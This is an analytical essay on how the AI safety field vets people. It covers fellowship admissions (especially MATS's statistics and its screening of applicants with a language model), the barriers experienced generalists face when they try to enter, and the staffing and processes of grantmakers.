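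Regrantors can have conflicts of interest too, perhaps more often than a central fund, because funders choose them for their connections. A researcher with a budget will hear first from colleagues and former students. Disclosing those ties would help donors, but choosing regrantors from outside existing networks would do more to find new people. Funders could start with the winners of the Alignment Project, since an economist at Yale probably knows able researchers whom no AI safety grantmaker has met.

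## Fellowships that reject most applicants

Most newcomers to AI safety research enter through a mentored fellowship that lasts a few months. MATS is the best known, and others include ERA, Pivotal, Astra and the Anthropic Fellows Program.

Employers value fellowships partly because the programmes vet candidates for them. Organisations short of senior staff want recruits who need little supervision, and a few months' work under a researcher they know is good evidence of that. Alumni seem to value the vetting too. When MATS asked former fellows in 2025 how the programme had helped them, research or technical skill accounted for 32 answers, while a stronger résumé, professional connections and a mentor's reference together accounted for 75. Rejected applicants therefore miss out on a credential as well as the training.

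An April 2026 review of the field's hiring needs found that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. The reviewer expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete a fellowship in 2026, possibly more than the field's full-time workforce. According to the review, programmes with thousands of applicants can spend very little time on each application, and many programmes admit fewer people than they have room for. The reviewer relied partly on their own research, which they had not yet published, so readers could not check how many programmes fit these descriptions.

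### From application to offer

Applicants usually describe their background and motivation, then take one or more tests, and mentors choose from those who remain. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), one applicant reports spending 22 hours applying to MATS. The general application took four hours, questions from individual mentors took 13, a coding test took two and a work test took three. The applicant did not receive an offer. The same person spent nine hours applying to SPAR, a remote programme that people can do part-time, and received an offer.

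The most detailed admission figures are in MATS (2026), a set of 31 analyses generated in May 2026. They read like an internal document, but they are unsigned and appeared outside MATS's website. Their text sometimes contradicts their tables, so the figures here come from the tables. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* covers the summer 2026 programme.

| Stage | Main filter | People remaining | Share of applicants |
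|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | none | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | a language model | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors | a score from a language model | 804 | 36.5% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor | mentors | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | mentors' rankings and available places | 126 | 5.7% |

Mentors ranked 63 people who did not get an offer from MATS and were put on a waiting list instead, so the programme had fewer places than people its mentors wanted.

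Organisers often say that mentors' time is the real shortage, and the same files support that claim. Each mentor or small team of mentors had about 200 applications on average. Reading each for ten minutes would take about 33 hours, before any interviews or work tests.

But MATS has sometimes been limited by its capacity to support fellows rather than by a shortage of mentors. For its winter 2024–25 programme, 87 prospective mentors asked for a total of 223 fellows, and MATS expected to admit 80. Some of those mentors may have been unsuitable, but even half of the fellows they requested would have exceeded the available places. MATS has since expanded from two programmes a year to three.

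A fellowship can also use less mentoring. PIBBSS's *Retrospective* on its 2023 programme describes 18 fellows and 11 mentors. A handful of the fellows pursued their own research without a mentor, which PIBBSS thought worked well, though it set a fairly high bar for them.

### Places left empty

If a programme has the money and mentors for 30 people but admits 25, a lack of places doesn't explain why it rejected the 26th. Its organisers can say that nobody else was good enough. According to the April review, unfilled places in policy fellowships might be a sign of too few suitable applicants, since some programmes with plenty of applications seemed to have trouble finding people who met the basic requirements. A weak fellow also takes up a mentor's time, so a mentor with room for two may reasonably prefer to supervise one.

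The other possibility is that a quick reading missed good applicants. In that case vetting capacity was the limit, as defenders of the field often say, but the rejections are not evidence that the applicants were weak. An organiser who cites both too little time to assess applicants and a shortage of good ones needs to explain how they know good ones are scarce.

Growth is a rough test, because a programme that doubles in size has to admit people it would earlier have rejected. A commenter on *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?* pointed out that Pivotal had grown from 15 places to 38, and guessed that the bar for the last person admitted had stayed about the same because interest had grown too. Programmes already collect ratings from mentors, and the ratings of the last few people admitted would be better evidence.

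### Why noisy selection misses most of the best people

How much a programme loses by leaving places empty depends on how well its scores measure ability. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 30 places, a 3% acceptance rate. Their scores correlate at 0.5 with their true ability, and both follow a bell curve. If the programme admits the 30 highest scorers, only about six of the 30 most able applicants get in.

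The organisers might never suspect a problem, because the average fellow would be more able than about 87% of applicants, far better than a lottery would achieve. But the next ten people on the list would on average be more able than about 82%, which is only slightly worse, so leaving ten places empty would do little to protect quality.

The table shows what would change if the scores were more or less accurate, or if applicants had more chances.

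| Selection | How many of the 30 ablest get an offer |
|---|---|
| One programme, correlation 0.3 | 3 (11%) |
| One programme, correlation 0.5 | 6 (20%) |
| One programme averaging two independent tests, each 0.5 | 9 (29%) |
| One programme, correlation 0.7 | 10 (34%) |
| One programme, correlation 0.9 | 18 (60%) |
| One programme with 90 places, correlation 0.5 | 12 (41%) |
| Three programmes with 30 places each, correlation 0.5 | 14 (48%) |
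| Five programmes with 30 places each, correlation 0.5 | 20 (65%) |

Even a selection method with a correlation of 0.9, far higher than any hiring method Sackett and colleagues reviewed, would miss 12 of the best 30 applicants. Several programmes together find more of them, but mostly because they have more places. A single programme with 90 places would find 12 of the 30, and splitting those places among three programmes would add only two.

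The rows with several programmes are also calculated as if everybody applies to all of them and the programmes make unrelated mistakes. Programmes that ask for the same references and reward the same experience will tend to reject the same people. At 22 hours per application, five applications would take 110 hours, so people with full-time jobs or children get fewer chances.

The assumed correlation of 0.5 is roughly in line with MATS's experience. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares information from applications with mentors' later ratings of the fellows. In three successive programmes, the application information explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings, equivalent to correlations of about 0.28, 0.58 and 0.51. The correlation among all applicants could be higher, because only the people MATS admitted were rated. It could be lower, because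 each analysis fitted its formula to only 55 to 67 people, and formulas fitted to so few people usually predict less well for new people.

MATS's coding test looks particularly weak. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* finds that scores on this standard test predicted who got into the same three programmes but not how mentors later rated them (the correlations with ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02). The selection process may partly explain this, because people admitted despite poor coding scores probably had other strengths. Still, the finding was consistent enough that the analyses recommend giving the test less weight or dropping it. Yale EA also found no evidence after two years that interview scores predicted how engaged people became after its effective altruism fellowship, and one autumn it admitted everyone it interviewed.

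People also disagree about what a fellowship should select for. In a public exchange in 2025, a critic told a MATS organiser that the quality of fellows had clearly fallen, and that half of them could not really explain why AI might threaten human existence. The organiser disagreed and said that technical ability had consistently risen because more mentors wanted people who were good at running experiments. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* supports neither claim very well. Mentors' average ratings, which cover research skill, knowledge of AI safety and mission alignment, stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of ten over four programmes, though mentors may have raised their expectations as fellows improved. Since the critic and the organiser value different things, the critic might think MATS was right to reject someone the organiser considers a false negative.

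### Screening with AI

Until 2026, each MATS mentor or team reviewed its own applicants. The winter 2026 programme added some central review. In summer 2026 a language model did much of the early screening, first removing applicants who clearly fell short and then grading the rest against written criteria. For experimental research, the largest track, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%.

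The model then adjusted the research part for relevance. Applicants kept all their research points if their experience directly matched the work they wanted to do, 85% if it was in a neighbouring subject, and 60% if it was in a distant one. This is sensible if a fellow has to be productive within weeks. But an excellent physicist could score below a mediocre researcher who already works on language models, even if the physicist would learn quickly.

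The score did agree somewhat with mentors' choices. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* calculates that, among experimental applicants who reached the mentors, a randomly chosen applicant whom a mentor ranked had a 68% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen applicant whom no mentor ranked. If the score were unrelated to mentors' choices, the figure would be about 50%.

The analyses then go beyond what their data support. MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* divides the applicants who reached mentors into tenths by score, and suggests automatically rejecting roughly the lowest 30 to 40%, "without dropping anyone who had a real chance". But mentors ranked 19% of the people in the lowest tenth and 30% of those in the third-lowest, compared with 38% in the highest. The lowest three tenths contained 32 of the 130 people mentors ranked, so even a 30% cut-off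 would have removed about a quarter of the people mentors wanted.

The model also advised each mentor on which applicants to consider. According to MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?*, it recommended 98% of the people mentors went on to rank. But it recommended going ahead in 91% of all cases, so random recommendations at the same rate would have included about 91% of those people. Mentors could also see the advice, which may have influenced their rankings. Used this way, the model posed little risk of wrongly screening out applicants, but it saved mentors little reading.

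The score that decided who reached the mentors had far more effect, and MATS has much less evidence about the people this score screened out. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes some exceptions. MATS let 14 people through because they were in the top tenth on the coding test, and mentors ranked five of them (36%), compared with 19% of all experimental applicants who reached mentors. However, the sample is tiny, and the coding test is itself a doubtful guide to performance.

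Another 14 people had trained with one mentor, who ran a separate selection process. All of them had failed the AI-scored stage, but eight were eventually ranked, mostly through that mentor's process. So the mentor, who had seen them work, often disagreed with the model's scores. The mentor may have favoured familiar people or known things about them that an application can't show. Either way, the scoring probably removed some people worth accepting.

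Mentors ranked none of the other 892 experimental applicants who failed this stage, but MATS did not pass these applicants to mentors in the usual way, so the lack of rankings is not evidence that the model scored them correctly. MATS could have tested the score by adding a random 80 of them to the mentors' pile without identifying them, which would have increased the mentors' reading by about a tenth.

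MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* compares the composite score with results on a five-hour engineering test that a team from Anthropic and OpenAI set. The correlation was 0.05. But only 87 people took the test, and all had passed several rounds of selection, which makes any correlation look weaker.

Applicants use AI too. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that detection software flagged at least one answer from 37% of the applicants it checked. On the question with the most answers, mentors ranked 5.1% of people whose text the software flagged and 9.7% of those whose text it classified as human. Such software makes mistakes and may flag people who use AI only to correct their English.

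The April review reported that staff at other fellowships were generally sceptical of letting AI review CVs, except sometimes to remove obvious mismatches. MATS's first screen, which passed 90% of applicants, was close to that cautious use, but its second stage used AI much less cautiously. Having people read all 2,203 applications for ten minutes each would take about 367 hours, or nine working weeks for one person. That is a lot for a small staff, but not obviously impractical for a programme that supports 120 fellows at a time.

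### Credentials and community ties

Critics of the field suspect that fellowships favour people from famous universities and people with friends in AI safety. Testing this requires comparing the people admitted with the people who applied, but programmes rarely publish enough information to do so.

MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* shows that mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants who had a referee from an AI safety organisation, but only 7.2% of the rest. The second figure includes many people who had listed no referee, often because they dropped out or failed early. Among applicants who gave at least one reference but none from an AI safety organisation, the rate was about 8.9%. Applicants with a referee in the field were roughly twice as likely to be ranked as those with only other references.

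That doesn't prove favouritism, because people with such referees have often done relevant research with them and would probably do better even if nobody read the references. The ties were also not essential, since 140 of the 189 people mentors ranked had no referee from an AI safety organisation.

MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* finds almost no relation between how many kinds of earlier AI safety involvement applicants listed and their success, which is encouraging for newcomers. Agreement with MATS's view of the dangers mattered more. Applicants put a list of AI risks in order, and mentors ranked 15.1% of the fifth whose answers came closest to a reference order, against 3.8% of the fifth furthest from it. An outsider can hold these views without knowing anyone in the community, but the exercise may also reward people who have absorbed the community's opinions,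 a weakness Muehlhauser saw in one of Open Philanthropy's work tests in 2018.

MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* gives success rates of 8.3% for men and 7.0% for women in summer 2026, a difference that could easily be due to chance. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports that 28% of applicants to the winter 2026 programme had doctorates, but gives no figure for those admitted. Neither compares applicants with fellows by university or country, which would test the charge about elite credentials.

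Other programmes publish even less about selection. Anthropic describes its fellows' research but doesn't appear to publish who applied. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* gives biographies, and at least one fellow had already completed two technical AI safety fellowships, including MATS. This suggests that programmes sometimes accept people the field has already vetted.

Fellowships far from London and the San Francisco Bay Area also attract many applicants. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* reports that a 2026 programme in Cape Town accepted about one applicant in 100. The ten fellows came from eight countries, including South Africa, Sudan, India and Brazil. That acceptance rate implies around 1,000 applicants, and nobody knows how many of the roughly 990 who were rejected could have done the work.

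### How alumni and rejected applicants fared

MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 have gone on to work in AI safety and that 10% have founded an organisation in the field. These are good results, but they depend partly on which alumni can be found and reply. In MATS's 2024 survey, 72 alumni of its first four programmes replied, a response rate of 46%, and 78% of those who replied were doing alignment work. The true figure would be 36% if none of the alumni who didn't reply were doing such work, and 90% if all of them were.

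Chris Clay collected LinkedIn profiles of more than 600 alumni of various programmes for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*. Clay's first results suggested that about 80% stayed in the field, but Clay warned that these results were quick and unreliable, and listed retention among the questions others should study properly. People who left the field may be harder to recognise on LinkedIn or may not have kept their profiles up to date.

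Over 40% of the first group in the Anthropic Fellows Program joined Anthropic full-time, according to *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, an unofficial copy of the programme's details. The company had watched them work for months, so hiring them shows real confidence in their ability, but the figure gives no information about the applicants the programme rejected.

Even an accurate figure of 80% wouldn't show how much the fellowship contributed. People who beat more than 90% of other applicants might have found AI safety work anyway. Or they might have been no better than many of those rejected, and employers might have hired them because MATS had accepted them. MATS's 2024 report found that the programme had made a large difference, but it relied on the accounts of alumni, who can only guess what would have happened otherwise.

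MATS could learn more by tracking the people on its waiting list. The 63 people on it in summer 2026 had all impressed a mentor, so they should be similar to those who narrowly received offers. If the fellows do much better over the next two years, the programme probably helped them. If both groups do equally well, able people who narrowly miss a place are finding other ways into the field. MATS already has the names, and the comparison would take a few days of searching.

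People who apply again already provide some evidence. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* shows that mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants in summer 2026 and 6.2% of first-timers. Returning applicants made up 86 of the 189 people ranked (46%). MATS did not record their earlier results, but presumably it had turned most of them down. Some will have improved since, and others may have been good enough all along. MATS has no such evidence about people who gave up after one rejection.

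*Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* describes how its writer, who lived in South Africa, applied to seven fellowships and was rejected by several before MATS offered a place. The writer and a co-author then gave the first spotlight talk at the programme's symposium. The fellowships that rejected the writer may well have missed a strong researcher, although a talk at the end of a programme is an early measure of success. People whom every fellowship rejected are also much less likely to write about it, so published accounts will tend to come from applicants who eventually got in.

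The writer blamed several kinds of noise unrelated to research ability. Unclear timetables and overlapping deadlines favour people with free time, and exam software sometimes fails during a test. The writer also suggested that fellowships that tell rejected applicants they were impressed should write them letters of recommendation to use at other programmes. This would save the next programme some vetting, but it would also make the programmes' decisions less independent, as Linch feared when funders share their opinions. A strong applicant with no letter might also look worse than before. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* proposes a more modest remedy, template rejection letters that direct people to other ways of learning and contributing.

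Low-barrier programmes give more people a chance to show what they can do. SPAR accepted about 300 people in one 2025 round, around three times as many as MATS. Taking that many is easier for SPAR because it is remote and pays no stipend. AI Safety Camp runs online research projects in teams, and Apart holds short research hackathons. Clay's data include 13 links between SPAR and MATS, nine between AI Safety Camp and MATS, and five between Apart and SPAR. So some people who took part in a programme that is easier to get into have also got into MATS, though the links don't show which programme came first or how many others tried and failed.

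The MATS organiser was willing to bet that the average SPAR participant has much less research impact than the average MATS fellow. That is probably right, but the average is the wrong measure for a programme meant to find overlooked people. If one in 20 SPAR participants became a good researcher whom MATS would have rejected, a round of 300 would find 15 of them. The other 285 would lower the average, but those 15 would be no less valuable.

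## Experienced professionals who try to enter the field

Fellowships mostly take people early in their careers, but many of the jobs that AI safety organisations struggle to fill require experience managing people, money or projects. The field loosely calls people who work in operations, management, communications and other jobs outside research "generalists". Topaz (2026), in *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers. It's generalists*, argued that they are harder to find than researchers. Yet experienced people who try to enter the field often report that they can't get in.

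*New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) is based on 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with people who lead organisations or help them find staff. Thirteen professionals, with 15 years' experience on average, described the move as the most complicated of their careers. At least three had left secure, well-paid jobs to attempt it. One went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Seven no longer felt able to keep trying. Most of the professionals came forward after the interviewers published an article about barriers to entry, so the sample probably includes too few people who found the move easy. The interviewers also did not separate those who had succeeded from those still trying.

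*Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) describes one case in more detail. Marais, a freelance web designer, spent six months treating paid work as a side project. In that time Marais redesigned the events page of AISafety.com and another organisation's whole website for free, took two careers advice calls, attended a large EA conference in London and completed a short course. Advisers and people at the conference confirmed that the field needed these skills, but by June Marais had only promising leads and no paid contract. One reader replied that if demand were so great, nobody would need months of unpaid work to get a job. However, six months is not very long for a change of career, and an organisation that accepts free work may not have the budget to pay for it. The unpaid work also gave employers something better than a CV to judge.

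### Hundreds of applicants and an empty post

According to Topaz, research jobs often attract dozens of qualified applicants. Other jobs may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom zero to five meet the core requirements. These are general competence, strong mission alignment and a good knowledge of the field, which employers call "context".

Requiring all three can make good applicants scarce even in a large pool. One organisation told the interviewers that it received 670 applications for a single post. If one applicant in ten met each requirement, and the three were unrelated, fewer than one of the 670 would meet them all. If the employer taught new staff about the field instead of requiring them to know it already, about seven would qualify. In practice, alignment and context tend to go together, while people with long careers elsewhere often have neither. According to the April 2026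 review of hiring needs, employers seeking senior operations staff were choosing between junior candidates who were aligned and senior candidates who were not.

A lot depends on how quickly a newcomer can learn. Several employers told the interviewers that a competent senior professional could pick up enough context within weeks for most generalist jobs. A commenter who had run a small AI safety group in Australia and New Zealand was sceptical, and thought it would take a lot of individual mentoring. The commenter argued that an accountant might never need to understand the field's strategy, but that an employer would have to limit how far other recruits could rise if they did not understand it. Another organisation might also later hire those recruits for jobs that didn't suit them.

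Topaz likewise thought outsiders could do finance, law and human resources, but that programme managers needed enough context to tell which projects were worth pursuing. That is a good reason to require context from someone who will set priorities, but not to require much of it from a web designer.

Employers have other reasons for caution. Some applicants use AI to tailor their CVs too closely to the advertisement to be authentic, and then can't discuss the experience they listed. One organisation found that people with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. gergo (2025), in *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles*, added that funders may treat a dismissal as a warning sign about the organisation. Some employers would therefore rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire. A reader who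 had worked in regulated finance said that firms there accept occasional bad hires as normal and worry more about unfilled posts.

One interviewee said that an employer spent 30 seconds on each CV, while a separate article that the interviewers cite mentions about five minutes per candidate. For 670 applications, the first pace takes about six hours and the second about 56 hours. An employer that puts its finalists through eight stages can probably spare 56 hours for CVs, which would give people with unfamiliar careers a better chance. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 applicants per round who seemed ready to advance, far more than Topaz's zero to five, though some of them would presumably have failed later tests.

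### How the filter builds on itself

The interviewers' earlier article, also from 2026, drew on seven interviews and one written reply, mostly from organisations working on governance or on bringing people into the field. All but one of the participants said or implied that they usually filled generalist jobs through personal connections. One small research organisation no longer had trouble hiring because a referral had solved its latest problem. Hiring through a network can therefore work well for each employer while excluding nearly everyone outside it.

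Topaz counted about 20 research fellowships but only about seven programmes for other work. Those programmes train about 300 people a year, far fewer than the fellowships do. Employers treat a research fellowship as evidence that a candidate knows the field and is committed to it. An experienced operations manager has little chance of earning such a credential and has to rely on personal contacts instead.

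Meeting people in the field can also require context. Peter Drotos, who has a background in hardware, had spent five to 15 hours a week for two years trying to move into AI safety. He felt his lack of context most at the beginning, because the careers advice and conferences that might have provided it already required a lot of it.

People who enter this way later interview candidates, and they recognise the credentials they know. Three organisations said in interviews that they had difficulty assessing credentials from outside the field. A public health worker with more than 20 years' experience said several people had told them that former government employees were too rigid for AI work. The worker replied that public health staff constantly have to act on new problems with too little information, which a hiring interviewer from a similar background would probably have known.

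A reader of the earlier article attributed the preference for insiders to tribalism, typical of a young community with little interest in outside views. The same reader criticised the interviewers for asking only people within the field about hiring, rather than asking older industries how they had solved the problem. The interviewers accepted the second point and said they did not have the data to settle the first. Their sample shows a preference for insiders but not the motive, since an employer who can't interpret a civil servant's CV may hire the same people as one who dislikes outsiders. The interviewers were also trying to enter the field, and acknowledged that this made them more likely to see a barrier.

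Another reader ran a careers bootcamp that attracted many experienced professionals, often generalists interested in AI safety. They were surprised to learn that employers were short of such people and asked the interviewers for introductions. So at least some of the shortage may come from employers and applicants not finding each other.

New programmes can filter applicants in the same way. In 2026 the AI safety organisations Constellation and Kairos set up the Generator Residency, a three-month programme for 15 to 30 generalists. It addresses the shortage of training, but Topaz described its intended participants as ambitious and junior. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, a commenter who agreed with the argument said that their own outreach had concentrated on organisers of EA and AI safety groups, who already know the field and have contacts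 in it.

*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* (2026) argues that it is unreasonable to ask established people to leave their jobs for a three-month programme with no guarantee of work afterwards. It recommends inviting people based on their record instead. The organisers of an event called Praxis, for example, picked champion debaters from competition results and invited them to two days of talks, with no application process. This saves vetting time because the competitions have already tested the guests, although it is doubtful that winning debates predicts how well someone would run an organisation.

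### Whether to try one's network first

Conor Barnes, who works on the 80,000 Hours job board, estimated that more than 80% of senior hires in the movement happen without a public advertisement, compared with about 20% of junior ones. If this impression is right, experienced outsiders can't apply for most of the jobs that suit them.

In *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* (2025), Siobhan Ball, an applicant who had been looking for work since January, argued that employers should use their networks more. She had applied for about 25 jobs at EA-aligned organisations, and each job attracted hundreds of applicants. Most were ordinary jobs, such as marketing or fundraising, that she thought many people could do well enough. She suggested that an employer could interview a handful of people from a shared directory or its professional network, and hold a full open round only if that failed. Ball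 wrote that anyone already in the network "probably did something meritorious to get there".

A hiring manager replied that networks reflect both merit and bias towards "people like us", and that an open round lets people apply without first meeting the right person. Ball said she meant professional contacts, not friends. But she had already worked at an EA organisation, so her rule would have helped her at the expense of strangers.

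Part of the dispute was about money. A recruiter claimed that a bad hire costs three to five times as much as a hiring round, and that hiring through networks makes a bad hire more likely. On those figures, network hiring that saved the whole cost of a round would still lose money if it raised the chance of a bad hire by more than 20 to 33 percentage points. Nobody offered good evidence on whether it raises that chance.

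That calculation also leaves out the benefit of finding someone better. In a 2024 survey of EA leaders, the median respondent valued getting their first choice instead of their second at $50,000 for a junior post and $225,000 for a senior one. By Ball's count only seven people answered, and a commenter pointed out that they knew their first choice as a colleague but their second only as an applicant. Suppose the real differences are a tenth as large ($5,000 and $22,500), and an open round costs $20,000, as Ball assumed, and gets the employer their first choice instead of their second. The round would then be barely worth holding for a senior post and not worth holding for a junior one. If Barnes's estimate is right, employers hold open rounds for junior posts but not for senior ones.

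Ben West, who had argued in 2019 for hiring untested people, was trying to hire generalists in 2026. In reply to Marais, he said it was hard to advertise for skill because the word "senior" might deter talented young people and "highly skilled" mostly tested applicants' confidence. Asking trusted contacts for referrals worked better, but it meant he did not hire from outside his circle. Mark Aiken, another applicant, answered that if everyone did this, the same people would just move between the same organisations.

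### Judging commitment in a stranger

Employers have good reason to care about mission alignment, because many pay less than technology companies and staff who believe in the work are less likely to leave for a better salary. But an employer may mistake a newcomer's ignorance of the field for indifference to it.

David Kristoffersson, a hiring manager at a small AI safety and governance group, told gergo that applicants must care about having an impact, take the risks seriously and have thought about the possibility that advanced AI will arrive soon, but need not know the field's people, events or jargon. When gergo suggested that they would need some of the terms, Kristoffersson answered that they had to understand the idea of fast AI development but did not have to know the phrase "takeoff speed". He also said that people enjoy using a group's language because it shows they belong. He had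 set out to hire more widely because he thought EA and AI safety groups hired too many insiders, but he did not report how those hires turned out.

BlueDot's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports similar views from more than ten hiring managers. They wanted applicants who could explain in their own terms why the work mattered, but did not require years of experience in AI safety. BlueDot also recommended its own 30-hour course as a way to show motivation, though it has an interest in promoting the course.

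In practice, screening is often cruder. Five people on the hiring side told the interviewers about questions that were meant to test values but measured familiarity with the community. The middle column of the table lists some of these signs and others that applicants described, and the last column gives suggested alternatives.

| What the employer wants to know | Sign that favours insiders | Check open to a newcomer |
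|---|---|---|
| Does the applicant take the risks seriously? | Attending events, using the right vocabulary | Explaining a risk and the best objection to it in plain language |
| Can they learn the context? | Having read the community's books and forums | A task based on reading that every applicant receives a week earlier |
| Will they stay? | Months of volunteering | Past career choices, then a short paid contract |

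These checks are imperfect, since an applicant can rehearse an explanation and someone who already has a job can't easily accept a short contract. But the insider's signs have similar faults. People can learn the vocabulary without believing any of it, and only those with savings or family support can volunteer for months. A commenter on *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* defended obstacles because they select for commitment, but acknowledged that family duties can stop committed people too.

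A more basic objection is that even an accurate test of value-alignment may be harmful. Carla Zoe Cremer made this argument in *Objections to value-alignment between effective altruists* (2020), drawing on five years' experience of EA. People who want to use resources efficiently prefer colleagues who agree with them, because they then spend less time arguing. Leaders therefore choose people who think as they do, and those who feel out of place leave or never join. Some who remain keep their criticism to themselves for fear of losing respect or funding, so the group works smoothly but becomes worse at noticing its own mistakes.

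Cremer also found no clear public definition of "value-aligned". EA organisations used the term to mean supporting the movement, sharing a worldview or working on the most important problems. *What actually is "value-alignment"?* argues that the phrase usually means accepting a package of philosophical, political and methodological views, and rarely just a dedication to doing good.

As evidence that EAs think alike, Cremer noted that 81% of EAs surveyed in 2019 leaned towards consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends on its results, compared with 23% of philosophers. But a movement about doing the most good will attract consequentialists even if nobody selects for them. Cremer acknowledged that there was little data on how differently EAs think.

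gergo replied to criticism of this kind that most of it applies less within a single organisation. A manager who has to argue about basic strategy with every recruit will get little else done. Cremer had accepted that agreement saves time in the short run. However, if most organisations apply the same test, the whole field can become uniform without anyone intending it.

For senior jobs that need a lot of context, gergo expected managers to prefer a less experienced insider to an experienced professional who might argue about which AI risks matter most, and to assume that older people were harder to persuade. An experienced outsider may be wrong about the risks, but may also be the person best able to spot a flaw in the plan. Geoffrey Miller, a commenter, said he had often met prejudice against older people in EA. Patrick Gruban, who had just turned 50 and works at Successif, a charity that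 helps experienced people move into AI risk work, said he had not. He found people receptive to his ideas when he was open to theirs.

### Outsiders who were hired

There is little evidence on how outsiders perform, and most of it comes from the interviews. One organisation hired a senior professional with no AI safety experience to deal with outside institutions. That person learned enough about the field within weeks and reportedly made the organisation much more effective. The participant who had done the most hiring thought experience at other non-profits was the best sign of a good operations recruit.

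Hiring insiders has drawbacks too. One participant described operations teams whose members had no operations background and whose work needed correcting. In another organisation, researchers had become managers out of duty and were using courses and AI tools to learn how to manage people. Such problems may not count as hiring mistakes, because the people involved are committed and already on staff.

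These are a few anecdotes, and employers may be more willing to describe outsiders who succeeded than those who failed. Nobody appears to have compared how insiders and outsiders later performed in similar jobs.

Short projects would produce better evidence at less risk. They would let an employer judge an outsider's work, as it already can with people it knows. One commenter on gergo's post connects lobbyists who have 20 to 40 years' experience with organisations working on policy. If the two sides work well together, the organisation can keep the lobbyist, and if not, it still gets expert help with a hard problem. Aiken suggested similar contracts for communications, recruitment and legal work.

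Instead of waiting to be hired, five of the professionals interviewed in *New talent is coming to AI safety* were building something independently, and three more were considering it. Employers may eventually be able to judge them by their results, although new ventures often fail for reasons unrelated to the founder's ability, such as a lack of money.

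## Who becomes a grantmaker

Funders have to hire the people who vet applicants. If they recruit mainly from people already in the field, they cause some of the vetting shortage themselves, and experienced outsiders have the same trouble becoming grantmakers as they have getting other AI safety jobs.

### How much money each grantmaker handles

Hazell estimated that there are 30 to 60 full-time-equivalent AI safety grantmakers, counting only people who investigate and recommend grants. He spent about 20 minutes on this estimate and had little confidence in it. Including programme leaders, advisers and people in similar jobs would raise the number to perhaps 70 to 90.

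These grantmakers directed hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. The forecasts in the *AI safety funder bulletin* add up to about $1.8 billion for 2026, though many are guesses and some money is counted twice. That would be $30 million per grantmaker if 60 people divided it equally. The newest large funder, the OpenAI Foundation, may give $250 million for AI safety with a staff of two.

While working at Coefficient Giving, Hazell regularly saw proposals that were plausibly good enough get rejected or wait too long because nobody had time to assess them. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker there, told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who left a major AI company to start an organisation. Both had other offers, and Brewer thought that with fewer staff Coefficient would probably have been too slow to fund them. (Coefficient is also 80,000 Hours' main funder.)

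Scott Alexander found the shortage of grantmakers hard to believe. In reply to Muehlhauser, he named five organisations that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million. He also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where temporary recommenders, sometimes including Alexander, work for a month or two and direct millions of dollars. He argued that Coefficient should be able to do the same, unless these recommenders do the job badly, in which case the fund should stop using them.

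Muehlhauser answered that a good organisation might lack money because it wanted other funders, extra money would do too little good, or Coefficient had no time to look at it again so soon. He added that his team would probably spend most of its new staff time on strategy and finding founders for new organisations, not on judging applications. So Coefficient is partly short of people who can create projects, and it is less clear that more of them would help. Aaron Scher, another commenter, had seen no evidence to justify confidence in this approach. Hazell believes it has worked well but says many of the best examples are too sensitive to publish.

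### The case for hiring from ordinary foundations

In June 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington advocacy group, argued that funders lacked expertise in politics and in grantmaking as ordinary foundations practise it. The post was the last of seven about AI governance funding. Its author had used LinkedIn and staff biographies to look up the AI safety grantmakers at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

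None of the grantmakers appeared to have made grants outside effective altruism. Six had other experience of mainstream non-profits, including one who had spent a decade in senior fundraising. In an earlier count, the author found that the grantmaking teams had four people with a research background for every political advocate. The author sent all five funders a draft and said that none of their corrections changed the main point.

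The author argued that such a team can't easily learn from its mistakes. A malaria funder can see whether malaria falls where it spends money, and so learn which ways of choosing grants work, but an AI governance funder may never know whether a policy paper made a catastrophe less likely. Without good feedback or outside training, the author argued, grantmakers rely on intuition and favour research because it is familiar.

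The author previously spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 counties in the western United States. Applicants knew in advance how many points they could earn for each result, such as up to eight for providing as many apartments as they had promised. Independent judges scored anything that could not be counted, and everyone could see the final scores. By contrast, Open Philanthropy rejected CAIP partly because it doubted CAIP's "political aptitudes", and it did not explain how it had assessed them.

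80,000 Hours broadly confirms that the process is informal, describing grantmakers who rely on rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar grants. One Long-Term Future Fund manager told the CAIP author that no functional fund anywhere had formal criteria. The author easily found foundations that publish scoring sheets, so the remark supports the charge that these grantmakers knew little about ordinary philanthropy.

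CAIP closed after the rejections, so its head had an obvious reason to think the process was bad. The census shows what experience the teams lacked, but it doesn't show that they chose worse grants as a result. Counting apartments is also much easier than scoring a think tank's influence, so the poor feedback the author complains about would make a points system harder to design.

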